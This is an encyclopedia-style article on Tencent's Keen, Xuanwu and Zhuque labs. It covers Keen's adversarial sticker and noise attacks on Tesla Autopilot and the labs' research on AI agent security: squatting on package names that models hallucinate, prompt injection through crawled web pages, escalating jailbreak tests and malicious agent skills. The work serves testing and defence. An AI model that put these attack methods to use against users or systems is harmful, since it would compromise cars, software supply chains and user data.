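# Tencent's Keen, Xuanwu and Zhuque security labs and their AI security research

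## The three laboratories and their leaders

Tencent, the Chinese internet company behind the messaging service WeChat, runs several laboratories that look for security weaknesses in software and devices, often those of other companies. Three of these laboratories have published work on artificial intelligence. Keen Security Lab became known for winning hacking contests and breaking into Tesla cars. The researcher Yu Yang founded Xuanwu Lab, which has studied products ranging from PDF readers to phone chargers and, since 2023, a growing number of AI systems. Zhuque Lab, founded in 2019, specialises in AI security.

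Much of the labs' work follows a routine older than modern AI. A researcher finds a flaw, writes a proof of concept (an input that triggers the flaw to show it is real) and tells the software's maker, who fixes it. A flaw is called a zero-day if the maker did not know about it when someone found it. Flaws that become public usually get a number in the CVE catalogue of known software flaws. AI products have ordinary flaws too. In January 2026, Tencent Xuanwu Lab published a warning about CVE-2025-67303, a flaw in ComfyUI-Manager, which is an add-on for a tool that lets people assemble AI workflows on screen. The flaw let an attacker with no account on the system take it over remotely. Xuanwu had reported it to the developers, who fixed it before the warning appeared.

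Other weaknesses are in the model itself rather than the code around it. An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, to make a machine-learning model produce a wrong output. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *[Open Source] A.I.G Releases Agent Security Drill SKILL* (2026) reports the lab's 2024 finding that repeated sequences of special characters could make models leak training data, including personal information.

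The risks are greater when a language model works as an agent, meaning that it plans and acts through tools, for example by running commands or installing software. In its work on coding agents, Tencent Xuanwu Lab contrasts them with earlier AI assistance, in which a person wrote the code and the AI completed it. A coding agent plans the task, picks the software components, changes files and runs commands. It also reads a lot of material that its user did not write, which makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, where a model follows instructions hidden in such material as if its user had given them. An agent's harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, steps to follow and checks on its work. Two agents built on the same model can perform quite differently if their harnesses differ.

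### Keen Security Lab

Tencent set up Keen Security Lab in January 2016 out of an existing research group, Keen Team. The lab describes itself as part of Tencent Security and says it studies computer and phone operating systems, applications, cloud computing and connected devices. In 2016 its reputation rested largely on Pwn2Own, a contest that awards prizes for breaking into up-to-date products. By then its members had won eight titles there, with wins in four consecutive years, and had taken the contest's overall title, Master of Pwn, together with the team behind Tencent's PC Manager software.

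Keen then turned to cars, and in September 2016 it remotely attacked a Tesla Model S, both while it was parked and while it was driving. *Free-Fall*, Tencent Keen Security Lab's slides from a later talk on the attack, shows how the lab chained several flaws to get from the car's wireless connections to its CAN bus, the internal network that its components use to exchange commands. The next summer Keen broke into a Model X, as Shen (2017) reported for *Fortune* in *This Tesla Investor's Tech Team Just Hacked the Model X*. As the headline indicates, Tencent was by then a Tesla shareholder.

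At Black Hat USA 2018, a large security conference, Keen presented what it calls the first remote hack of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, on a Model S. According to Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Tesla fixed the vulnerability immediately after learning of it. In the same study, Keen went on to test how Autopilot could be misled about the road and the weather.

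Wu Shi and Lü Yiping are both linked with Keen, but it remains unconfirmed whether either has directed the lab, in which years, or who heads it now. Keen's page about itself mentions Wu (as "Wushi") only as a nominee for a lifetime achievement prize at the Pwnie Awards, the security field's own honours, for ten years of contributions to research. The nomination is evidence of his standing among researchers, but not of his post. No dated statement about AI by either of them has been found. The page describes the 2016 contest as recent news and omits the Autopilot research, so its content is about a decade old and a poor guide to what Keen does in 2026.

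### Xuanwu Lab

Yu Yang, who goes by "Tombkeeper" or "TK" online, trained in medicine and chose computer security because, he said, the research requires only a computer. The fullest account of how he ran Xuanwu is *Bra Asks Tombkeeper*, an interview with Sam Ng, a security entrepreneur and former Tencent Cloud manager. Ng introduces Yu as the lab's founder and as one of three people worldwide to win a Microsoft bounty for new ways to bypass the protections in its software and new defences for them. Yu received $100,000. The interview is undated, but the two men discuss the Chinese quantum computer Jiuzhang and a Covid case in Chengdu as recent news, which places it around the end of 2020. The lab was operating by 2015, when it began the software catalogue described below.

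Yu told Ng that about 60 percent of Xuanwu's work served Tencent's own business and was mostly hidden from the public, while the other 40 percent served society at large and made up most of what the public saw. If that split still holds, the lab's publications are not a representative sample of its work. He also said that Xuanwu had picked a wrong direction only "0.5 times" since its founding. The half was a project that failed but led to a post explaining why it could not work, which other researchers then cited.

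In 2019 the lab's researchers published an analysis of a flaw in Adobe's PDF software that had survived for six years because Adobe had not completely fixed a similar one. In 2020 they described BadPower, an attack that makes a fast charger deliver too much voltage and can burn out the device plugged into it. They also found a flaw in Apple's operating systems that gave an attacker high privileges on Macs and iPhones. Yu said it also worked on the first MacBook Air with Apple's M1 chip.

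Tencent Xuanwu Lab moved into AI gradually. It said in a January 2024 post that it had begun researching AI for security before ChatGPT was released. The post introduced a bot that uses a language model to sort through the alerts, many of them false, that monitoring software raises on company computers. A month earlier, a Xuanwu researcher had published a method for removing private details from a prompt on the user's own device and restoring them afterwards. In March 2025 the lab explained how it ran a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on a machine that had no graphics chips and cost about 38,000 yuan. The machine produced at most 7.17 tokens (word fragments) a second, which is slow, but a private copy keeps data in-house and makes a model easier to study. Since then Xuanwu has written mainly about attacks on AI agents, about the browsers that AI services run on their own servers, and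 about using AI to find flaws.

Xuanwu uses the name Atuin for three different things. The oldest is a catalogue of software that the lab began in 2015. The other two are the Atuin plugin, which users add to a coding agent, and Atuin AI, a system of several cooperating agents that searches software for flaws. The lab does not always make clear which one it means. Its website uses the tag "atuin" both for a post on agent safety, about the components that coding agents choose, and for a post on a flaw that the lab's automated flaw-finding engine discovered in a cryptography library.

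That second post, from November 2025, is also the latest trace of Yu at the lab. Its byline lists Guancheng Li, Xiaolin Zhang and "Yang Yu of Tencent Xuanwu Lab". All three names put the family name last, so the third is very probably Yu Yang. If so, he was still doing research at Xuanwu five years after the interview, which fits his remark to Ng that he was the oldest member of the team and still contributed directly to its work. Yu founded Xuanwu and spoke for it around 2020, but the byline gives no job title, so it is unclear whether he still heads the lab in late 2026.

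### Zhuque Lab

Tencent Zhuque Lab says it was founded in 2019 under the Tencent Security Platform Department. Unlike the other two labs, it is not well known for earlier work on phones or cars. It says it works on the security of language models and agents, the use of AI for security work, and the detection of AI-generated content. Its products include the Zhuque AI Detection Assistant, which estimates whether a text or image was generated by AI, A.I.G, an open-source platform for testing AI systems, and a "threat matrix" that classifies attacks on AI from the attacker's point of view. The lab says it has helped NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft and several open-source projects, including Linux, fix serious flaws.

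Its output in 2026 falls on both sides of the subject. The post list around Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Vghost* has two Linux flaws, one of which the lab credits to a system of its own, Corvus AI, next to prompt-injection tests of a product named DeepSeek Harness. The same researchers thus use AI to attack ordinary software and ordinary attack methods to test AI. This year they have also described Blue Team Bot, an automated system for attack testing, whose name follows the Chinese convention in which blue is the attacking side. (In English usage the attackers are red, hence "red teaming" for testing a system by attacking it with its owner's consent.)

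Zhuque's page lists no director. The best-documented figure above the lab is Yang Yong. A 2018 speaker page from the security conference Hack In The Box (HITB), *Yong Yang General Manager, Tencent Security Platform Department*, lists him as head of the lab's parent department and a vice president of Tencent Cloud Computing. It also credits him with founding the Tencent Security Response Center and with 17 years in network security. Yang is the first author of a technical report that Zhuque published in 2026, so he was still involved in its research then. Neither source shows that he runs the lab day to day or still holds the 2018 post.

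### What they have said about AI

The three laboratories have published a lot of research, but their leaders have said little publicly about AI. No dated statement by Yang Yong on the subject has surfaced, and only one remark by Yu Yang has. When Ng asked him what the next decade would bring, Yu said that security follows digital technology, as it had followed users from desktop computers to phones and the cloud, and that it would follow technology to 5G, AI and connected devices if that was where technology was going. This was a safe forecast, and it did not address whether AI would favour attackers or defenders.

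Yu told Ng that time is the hardest part of security. People judge a system by how secure it is today, but an attacker who gets in after three months, or two years, has still won. Defenders have to keep attackers out that whole time, even as new flaws and attack methods appear. He applied the same reasoning to quantum computers. Attackers can store encrypted data now and decrypt it once the machines exist, so defenders have to switch to new encryption well before then.

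Zhuque's researchers, speaking for the lab and not as its leaders, have since made their own argument about AI and time. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Discovering 33 zero-day vulnerabilities* (2026) concluded that AI was shortening the whole timeline of attack and defence. It appeared on April 9, two days after the American AI company Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days in all the major operating systems and browsers and could write working attacks by itself. The paper cited security experts' prediction that models anyone can download might catch up within six months, after which any ransomware gang could turn flaws into weapons quickly and cheaply. If that is right, Yu's problem gets worse in one respect, since an attacker no longer needs two years of patience. But defenders can use the same tools to look for flaws first, and according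 to the paper's title, Zhuque found 33 this way.

In June 2026, Tencent Zhuque Lab argued that filters written in code were no longer enough to secure AI systems once models could understand natural language, because nobody can cover every dangerous intention with "a few if-else statements". A dangerous request can be worded in any number of ways, and a filter written to catch some of them will miss the rest. The lab's position departs from the older approach that Yu had described to Ng, in which security products recognise an attack by its characteristics, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a particular germ.

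Tencent's most detailed recent statement on securing AI came from Zhu Dianjun, a vice president of the group and its editor-in-chief, who is not one of the three laboratories' leaders. Zhu spoke on September 15, 2026 at a forum on AI security governance in Jinan, part of China's national cybersecurity week. Zhu's main point was that the more capable a model is, the heavier the responsibility for its security, which is also the headline of *China Science Daily*'s report on the speech (赵, 2026, *腾讯朱殿君：模型能力越强，安全责任越重*).

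Zhu described Tencent's protections for each stage of a model's life. During training, Tencent keeps computing resources in an isolated zone so that data and model files do not leak. When the model runs, trusted hardware protects users' information from theft and tampering. In the finished application, a firewall checks the model's inputs and outputs to stop threats such as prompt injection. Zhu described three further layers for agents. A sandbox limits what the agent can access and blocks abnormal operations as they happen. Managers grant permission for each tool separately and keep a record of its use. Tencent's security staff check third-party skills, the packages of instructions and code that users add to an agent, and the people who supply them.

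The firewall is a filter, so if Zhuque is right, it will let some attacks through. The sandbox and permissions matter because they limit the damage an agent can do after it has accepted a malicious instruction. The design is sensible, but Zhu was also presenting Tencent's commercial security products, several by name, and the report of the speech contains no figures on how often any of these layers stops an attack.

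## Keen's 2019 tests on Tesla Autopilot

In 2019 Tesla's Autopilot could keep a car in its lane, adjust its speed to the traffic ahead and change lanes once the driver confirmed, but the driver still had to watch the road and be ready to take over. Keen already knew Tesla's cars well from hacking them remotely. According to the lab's *Free Fall Hacking Tesla From Wireless To CAN Bus*, ten days after Keen reported its 2016 attack on the Model S, Tesla released an update that added code signing, a check that new software comes from the manufacturer. In 2017 Keen remotely opened the doors and boot of a Model X and operated its brakes and lights, Shen reported, and Tesla patched those flaws too.

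Keen had first hacked the Autopilot computer for its 2018 talk. Full control of the computer let the lab study how Autopilot turned camera images into driving decisions, and it published three results in March 2019. It set off the wipers on a dry windscreen, used stickers on the road to make the car steer into the oncoming lane, and steered the car remotely with a gamepad.

### From the cameras to the neural networks

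Tencent Keen Security Lab tested a Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware version 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. The cameras recorded a wider range of brightness than the neural networks could accept, so a program compressed the range in each image before passing it to the network for that camera. One large network handled most tasks for the main forward-facing cameras, including lane detection. A separate network checked images from a wide-angle camera for rain. Other code combined the results into a map of the car's surroundings, which a controller used to steer.

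Keen located the points in memory where images entered a neural network and where the results came out, so it could swap in an altered image and measure the effect. Such digital tests are useful for working out what to put in front of the camera, but they are a poor model of a real attack, because anyone who can replace images inside the computer already controls it and doesn't need to fool it. In its physical tests, Keen placed real objects in the camera's view, which an attacker could do without breaking into the car.

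### Automatic wipers

Conventional automatic wipers use an optical sensor that measures how much light the windscreen reflects, which falls when raindrops land on the glass. Tesla instead used the wide-angle camera and a neural network that gave each image a score between 0 and 1 for the likelihood that the windscreen was wet. Software then set the wiper speed by comparing the score with a threshold and taking the driver's sensitivity setting into account.

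Keen could not follow the network's internal calculations, so it treated the network as a black box, feeding in images and reading the scores. Standard methods for attacking a black box need a lot of computation, and every trial on the car took at least a second. The lab used a search method called particle swarm optimisation. It added 50 different patterns of random noise to an image and had the car's own computer score the results. The method then shifted each pattern towards both its own best version so far and the best version found by any of the 50. After several rounds the score had risen from 0.0113 to 0.8204, although a person could hardly tell the altered image from the original. When Keen loaded the altered image into the car, the wipers started.

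That image worked only in software, since nobody can adjust every pixel that a camera records. Keen then confined the noise to a patch, which still scored above the threshold but was hard to reproduce physically with the right shape and brightness. So the lab put a television in front of the car's camera and used the car's scores to improve the picture on the screen. Fine speckles had little effect, perhaps because the camera could not resolve them. A computer-graphics pattern that resembles water or stone worked as well as sprinkling water on the windscreen.

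In a reply that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with its findings, Tesla said that drivers would never face a television directly in front of the windscreen and that the result was not a safety or security issue. Tesla added that its manual described the automatic wiper setting as a beta version and that drivers could always work the wipers by hand. Keen had suggested that an attacker might use a roadside screen or the advertising displays in the rear windows of Chinese taxis, but it did not report testing either. Tesla's argument is stronger, because unwanted wiping is mostly a nuisance. Keen's more useful observation was that the older, simpler optical sensor, which Tesla had replaced with a neural network, does not have this weakness.

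### Lane recognition

The lane tests matter more, because Autopilot steered by the lanes it detected. Keen first tried to make a real lane line disappear. In digital images, heavy noise on the left-hand line or patches around it removed the line from the network's output, while weaker noise left it almost intact. The lab then laid patches around a real line on the ground, and the line vanished from the car's display. But Keen expected a driver to notice even the smallest change that worked. The lab concluded that lane recognition was robust against this attack, and guessed that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines.

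The network's ability to recognise a lane from scraps of paint suggested that it might also detect a lane where none existed. Keen added three small squares to a digital image of the road, and the network detected a lane there with high confidence. The lab then put small stickers on the ground at an intersection, where the painted lines stop and the car has to find their continuation on the far side. It switched on Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, and the car followed the stickers as though they continued the line on its right. Halfway across, the software mistook the real left-hand line of the road ahead for the right-hand one, and the car drove into the oncoming lane.

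Tesla called this "not a real-world concern" because drivers can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes, and should always be prepared to. In FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*, experts agreed that the test highlighted safety concerns but said it fell outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles.

Keen objected to the design, arguing that the car had steered by the vision result alone, and that software able to recognise a lane as leading into oncoming traffic should have rejected it. Both sides can be right, since an attentive driver may well prevent a crash, but the software should still not depend on one to correct an error caused by a few stickers. Keen's evidence does not show that the car relied on vision alone, though, because the lab treated the controller as a black box and saw little point in analysing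 its code. The test established that no other check stopped the car at this intersection, but Autopilot may still have had other checks.

Keen returned to the attack with researchers from two universities. Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Too Good to Be Safe*, used the same car model and software version, but replaced trial and error with a score for each possible marking:

S = V_lane / V_perturb

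Here V_lane is the visibility of the false lane in the network's output, and V_perturb is the visibility of the marking in the camera image. A high score means a faint marking produces a strong false lane. The search found effective markings for all five camera images the researchers tried, and long, thin ones worked best. The top score ranged from about 108 on dirty ground to 579 on clean, bright ground.

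On a real road, white stickers one centimetre wide made Autopilot detect a false lane in both bright and dark conditions. The effect was weaker when the stickers lay at an angle. The researchers then let the car use Autosteer to cross an intersection at more than 40 km/h. It swerved 5.1 metres and continued in the oncoming lane while nobody touched the controls. Tesla confirmed to Jing and colleagues that the attack could change the car's behaviour, repeated that drivers must pay full attention, and mentioned no plan to fix the weakness.

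The researchers conceded that a driver who knew of the attack and watched the ground might notice the stickers. But they expected drivers to pay less attention with Autosteer on, and cited earlier research that people take 1.2 to 1.35 seconds to react to something unexpected. At 40 km/h, a car travels 13 to 15 metres in that time. This is a good reason to doubt that a driver can always take over in time, although the researchers did not test any drivers.

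### Steering by gamepad

To steer the car with a gamepad, Keen first took over the Autopilot computer through ordinary software flaws, then altered the steering commands that the computer sent to the power steering. This did not require fooling a neural network. The gamepad was connected to a mobile device, which exchanged data with the car over 3G or Wi-Fi. Tesla had protected the commands with counters and timestamps, so Keen changed genuine commands inside the program that sent them instead of forging new ones.

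How much Keen could control the steering depended on what the car was doing. Keen could steer without restriction when the car was parked and at high speed under adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for traffic. After a shift from reverse to drive, the computer seemed to behave as if the car were parking itself, and remote steering worked at around 8 km/h. Keen also reported steering the car when the driver had not activated Autopilot, but its white paper is vague about how reliably this worked.

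Tesla said it had fixed the main vulnerability with an update in 2017 and followed it with another in 2018, both before Keen reported this research. It also said it had never seen a customer affected. According to Keen's paper, the flaw that gave the lab control of the computer still worked in version 2018.6.1, and Tesla fixed it in version 2018.24. If Tesla was referring to the same flaw, the 2017 update did not fully fix it.

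Engineers can repair a flaw like this by correcting the faulty code, but the lane weakness doesn't come from a single faulty line, so Tesla would have had to retrain the network or add checks around it. The Register's *FYI* (2019) reported that it was unclear whether Tesla had fully fixed the lane and wiper flaws.

### Reception and limits

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, praised the research on Twitter on April 1, 2019, calling it "Solid work by Keen, as usual". He did not single out any of the three results, so his praise does not show that he accepted Keen's argument about lanes. InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* reports that Tesla said the report did not qualify for a payment under its bug bounty programme, but had taken "an extraordinary amount of time, effort, and skill". Tencent owned 5 percent of Tesla at the time, according to Song's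 *Tencent lab publishes findings on Tesla Autopilot flaws*.

Keen's demonstration on one car proved that the failure was possible. It also showed that other parts of Autopilot do not always catch a mistake by the lane detector. But Keen did not report how many times it ran the intersection test or how often the car followed the stickers, and the 2021 paper does not give those numbers for its own driving test either, so a success rate cannot be calculated for either test. The later researchers varied the light and the angle of the stickers when they measured whether the software detected a false lane, but they described only one intersection where the car followed it. Heavier traffic or a different road layout might change the outcome. Both papers also cover software from 2018, so they do not show how a current Tesla would respond to the same stickers.

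### Later cars and later tests

Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), can follow a route, turn, change lanes and park, but a driver must supervise it. Cars using it have driven on the wrong side of the road without any attacker. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into about 2.88 million Teslas with FSD after cars ran red lights and entered opposing lanes, according to 新浪网's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). The regulator was examining 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to the Xinhua report in 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026).

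A year later, Tesla confirmed that driver assistance was engaged when one of its cars crossed a median and killed a man (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). The cause of the crash is not public, and nothing suggests an attack. Still, the check Keen wanted, which would reject a lane that leads into oncoming traffic, would be useful even if nobody ever put stickers on a road.

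Researchers have tested attacks on several other production cars, mostly with traffic signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported altered signs that consistently fooled one car's sign reader. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested three published methods for hiding a sign from the software on four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two worked every time, both against the same car's stop-sign detection. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers. The researchers did not name the cars they tested, but a 2023 Tesla Model 3 was among the five candidates.

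Part of the reason may be that three of the four cars kept a sign in memory once they had detected it, even after the researchers had hidden it for a minute. An attacker trying to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed throughout the approach, while a false sign only has to be detected once. Keen had similarly found that lanes were hard to erase and easy to fake, but it suspected that the training data was the cause.

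False signs have done better on real cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that two production cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing warning, with a 97 percent success rate over ten passes in each scenario. The researchers judged success by the cars' displays, so the figure does not measure whether a car would have braked.

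*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reported a 100 percent collision rate for an attack on automated lane centering, including in tests with automatic emergency braking. More recent research shows that an attacker may not be necessary. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of 14 kinds of ordinary but misleading sights, such as shadows, reflections and tyre marks. The accuracy of conventional lane-detection models fell by about 5 points on average, but the effect on driving was much larger. In a simulator, tyre marks caused OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system used in real cars, to drive into a wall. A small robot completed 80 percent of its runs on a model road without the illusions and 22.5 percent with them.

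These results weaken Tesla's objection that Keen had artificially altered the road, although they did not come from tests on production cars. Shadows and tyre marks appear on real roads without anyone trying to deceive a car.

Errors in one component can also be harmless. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks that caused more than 70 percent misdetection in one part of a driving system without changing the whole system's behavior. A model's error rate is therefore a poor guide to how a car will behave, so Keen's test on a moving car remains valuable despite its missing numbers.

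Other recent attacks target the maps that some driving systems build from camera images while driving. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an attack that uses cheap, subtle roadside interference. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) describes a test in which researchers used chalk on a closed road to reproduce attacks designed to remove road boundaries from such a map or add false ones. A Tesla Model 3 carried their camera, but they analysed the footage with a research model, so the results do not apply to Tesla's software.

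Researchers have given less attention to Tesla's main defence in 2019, that the driver would take over. Earlier research largely ignored both driver intervention and built-in safety systems, according to *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), which simulates attacks on OpenPilot and includes driver reactions and emergency braking. The defence is also harder to apply to Tesla's Robotaxis, which are meant to carry passengers without anyone at the wheel. In October 2026 NHTSA was reviewing a petition over claims that Robotaxis speed in school zones, and it estimated the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles, according to Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026).

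## Tests of AI agents by Xuanwu and Zhuque

A coding agent can create a security problem without any attacker, by choosing the wrong software. Most programs depend on packages of code that other people have written and published, and in a coding agent, a language model chooses them. In February 2026, Chen, a researcher at Xuanwu, published "Ghost Dependencies", a study of what can go wrong with those choices.

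### Ghost dependencies

Models tend to pick old versions of packages, because those versions appear often in their training data. An old version may contain a flaw that was fixed in a later one, and attackers can search for AI-built websites that still have the flaw. Models also sometimes make up names of packages that don't exist. Anyone can register an unused name in a public package repository, so an attacker can upload malicious code under a made-up name and wait for an agent to install it.

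Attackers have long done the same with misspellings of popular package names. Chen argues that agents make the problem worse, because the names a given model invents follow patterns, while people's typos are random. A developer can also look up an unfamiliar package before installing it, whereas an agent usually installs it without checking.

Chen tested one model, identified only as "Model A". It was among the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, and scored nearly as well as the best models on coding benchmarks. When asked for Python websites, it almost always listed package versions from 2023 or earlier. In a controlled experiment, Chen had a mainstream coding agent build a complete web application with Model A. The application included an old package version with a known flaw that would have let an outsider steal data from the application's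 database.

Agents invented package names in response to more unusual requests, such as one for packages to make a website look better. In these tests, Model A made up names up to 40 percent of the time. Chen does not give the number of trials or an average, so the figure is only the worst case for one model on unusual requests. It is a poor guide to how often agents invent packages in ordinary work.

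Chen then registered one of the nonexistent package names that Model A often generated, using the version numbers the model was likely to specify. The placeholder contained no executable code. It had more than 500 downloads in 20 days, not counting automatic copying between mirror servers. That was close to a thousandth of the real package's total and well above the level for unused packages in the same repository.

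It is unclear from the count who or what downloaded the placeholder. Coding agents may have, but the total would also include downloads by people who mistyped a name and by security scanners that fetch new packages. The comparison with unused packages only partly addresses this, because scanners may fetch new uploads more often than old ones. A batch of random names registered on the same day would have been a better control. Even if agents made every download, there is no evidence that they were running Model A, and the test does not show how other models behave. The attack is still plausible, and it costs so little that an attacker could profit even if it rarely worked.

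Conventional scanners check a project's packages after the code is finished, when an agent has already installed them. Chen's defence, the Atuin plugin, uses a feature of coding agents that lets other software intervene just before an action. The plugin starts whenever the agent is about to save a list of packages or run an install command. It looks up each package in Xuanwu's software catalogue, checks the version against a database of known flaws, and looks for invented names and known malicious packages.

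If the plugin finds no problem, the agent carries on. If it can repair the problem, it substitutes a patched version or the correct package name without interrupting anyone. If it can't, it warns the agent of the risk and prompts it to try again. When it detects a malicious package, it blocks the action and raises an alarm. In Chen's demonstration, an agent listed a nonexistent package and an outdated version of Django, a common web framework, and the plugin corrected both before the agent saved the list.

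Checking before installation makes sense, because a malicious package can do harm as soon as it is installed. The silent repairs are harder to defend, because a newer version can break code written for the old one and the plugin has to guess the correct package name, yet the user may never learn that the version or name has changed. Chen shows the plugin working but does not say how often it misses a bad package or makes a wrong correction. Xuanwu is also exploring ways to use HaS (Hide and Seek), its 2023 method for masking private data in prompts, to hide passwords that coding agents would otherwise send to cloud models.

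### Attacks through web pages

Xuanwu has also studied attacks that reach an AI system through the material it reads. At Black Hat in August 2025, the lab presented a form of prompt injection that could take over an agent and run an attacker's commands on the computer the agent was using.

Tencent Xuanwu Lab's *AI Web Crawler Security White Paper* (2026) covers the browsers that AI services run on their own servers to fetch pages. These browsers are complex, run code from strangers, and may be connected to internal databases and shared by many users. Li and Wang found that attackers could run their own code through several AI products, which together serve more than a billion people. In all four cases they describe, the browser was out of date. They recommend switching off features that the service doesn't need, two of which accounted for nearly 40 percent of Chrome's high-severity flaws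 from 2023 to 2025. They also recommend cutting the browser off from the internal network, making its file system read-only and, where possible, starting a fresh browser for each task. Xuanwu's open-source tool SEChrome adds limits on which files the browser can open and which programs it can start. It stopped every attack the researchers tried on old versions of Chrome. Its faster mode slowed the browser by less than 2 percent, and a mode that works on more systems slowed it by 11 to 33 percent.

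### A.I.G and its four layers

Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Time for an AI Health Check?* (2025) introduced A.I.G, a platform that then covered jailbreaks, flaws in the software that runs AI models, and MCP servers, which offer tools to AI applications through the common standard MCP. By June 2026 it could also test skills and working agents, as *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains. That paper's contributor list names Zheng Xing as head of Zhuque and shows that Yang Yong still headed the lab's parent department.

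The researchers argue that no single method can test a whole AI system, because different weaknesses need different kinds of evidence. Matching text patterns can't show whether someone can jailbreak a model, and reading source code usually won't show that a company left a server open to the internet. They divide the system into four layers and, for each one, use the method that needs the fewest resources to produce the necessary evidence.

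A travel company might run the model behind its customer-service agent on its own server, using a program called Ollama. An MCP server could let the agent look up bookings, and a skill from a public hub could give it instructions for handling refunds.

A.I.G would start with the infrastructure, where it looks for known flaws in known software. It sends requests to the server, identifies Ollama from the replies, tries to read the version and looks for matching entries in its rules. A match is signature evidence, a recognisable mark that a fixed rule can find quickly and consistently. Some rules also confirm the problem, for instance by requesting a private configuration file and checking that the server returns it.

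The rules cover 75 AI components and include 1,443 for vulnerabilities, but Yang, Zheng and colleagues note that these counts "describe scope, not effectiveness". Of the vulnerability rules, 87 produce a warning whenever A.I.G identifies a component, whatever its version. Some of these concern flaws that affect every version. A.I.G also skips the version check for other rules when it can't read the version, so if the travel company had updated Ollama but hidden the version number, it could receive warnings about flaws it had already fixed. This is reasonable for a first scan, and A.I.G grades its findings by confidence, but it is somewhat at odds with the researchers' claim of "near-zero false positives" at this layer.

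The second layer is the agent's tools. The booking server might send customers' data to a stranger, or the refund skill might contain hidden instructions. Fixed rules work poorly here because the same action can be harmless in one tool and suspicious in another. For example, there is good reason for a skill that manages settings to read a password file, but not for a translation skill. A.I.G therefore uses a language model as an auditor to assess what the code and text mean.

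The auditor first works out what the project is for, then searches the code for flaws and finally reviews its findings to remove false alarms. Many of its instructions concern what not to report, because models tend to report too much. Prompt injection could mislead the auditor too, so A.I.G instructs it to treat the files it reads as data, limits which files it can open and never runs the skill being examined.

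Outside researchers tested an earlier version of this auditor on 120 malicious MCP servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) judged A.I.G's results insufficient, though better than those of a rival scanner that caught only four servers. A scan took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50.

The third layer is the agent's behaviour. The travel company can find out whether its agent would show one customer another's booking only by talking to it, so A.I.G sends it messages as a customer would. It starts with mild requests and becomes more forceful only if the agent refuses. Because every message costs money, it stops testing for a flaw once it has confirmed one case. When possible, it plants a marker and checks whether the marker appears in the agent's reply, which is stronger evidence of the agent's behaviour than a model's opinion of the reply. The booking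 test is less clear-cut, because the tester has to know who is entitled to see the data.

Finally, A.I.G tests the model's resistance to jailbreaks. A model that refuses one wording of a harmful request may comply with another, so A.I.G applies more than 26 attack techniques to requests from 16 datasets, which hold about 7,200 in total. Another model judges the answers, producing a success rate that the company can compare across models.

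The scheme is a sensible guide to which test to run, and it explains why a clean result from one scanner doesn't show that a whole system is safe. The last two layers are less distinct than Yang, Zheng and colleagues suggest. A single leaked booking proves that the agent can leak, but it could still leak after a hundred refusals, so the travel company would want a rate there too. The theory also doesn't show how well A.I.G carries out each test, and the researchers publish detection rates only for skills.

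### Detecting malicious skills

Early in 2026, attackers uploaded 1,184 malicious skills to ClawHub, the public hub for the OpenClaw agent, and users installed them 247,000 times, according to Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Who is the strongest gatekeeper for Agents?* (2026). Hubs responded by adding scanners, but the scanners often flag different skills. In a comparison of three scanning methods on 67,453 ClawHub skills, 81.9 percent of the flagged skills were flagged by only one method.

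Zhuque and Wu Baoyuan's group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, built SkillTrustBench to compare scanners. They cleaned and balanced a collection of 62,652 real skills and inserted attacks into some of them, producing 5,520 test cases. The cases cover nine classes of threat, including careless code by developers who meant no harm.

The published scores use a fixed tenth of the benchmark to save money. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard* describes it as 285 malicious, 105 suspicious and 166 normal skills, and counts the malicious and suspicious ones together as risky. Yang, Zheng and colleagues ran A.I.G on it with nine different models while keeping the instructions the same. They ranked the models by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines recall (the share of risky skills that A.I.G flagged) with precision (the share of flagged skills that really were risky):

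F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Claude Opus 4.6 came first with a score of 0.985. Its rates imply that it missed one of the 390 risky skills and raised false alarms on 11 of the 166 normal ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash missed 14 but raised only two false alarms, while GPT-5.5 missed four and raised 31. The online leaderboard lists Claude's exact figures under DeepSeek v4 Flash, which came fifth in the report, so either the report or the leaderboard is probably mislabelled.

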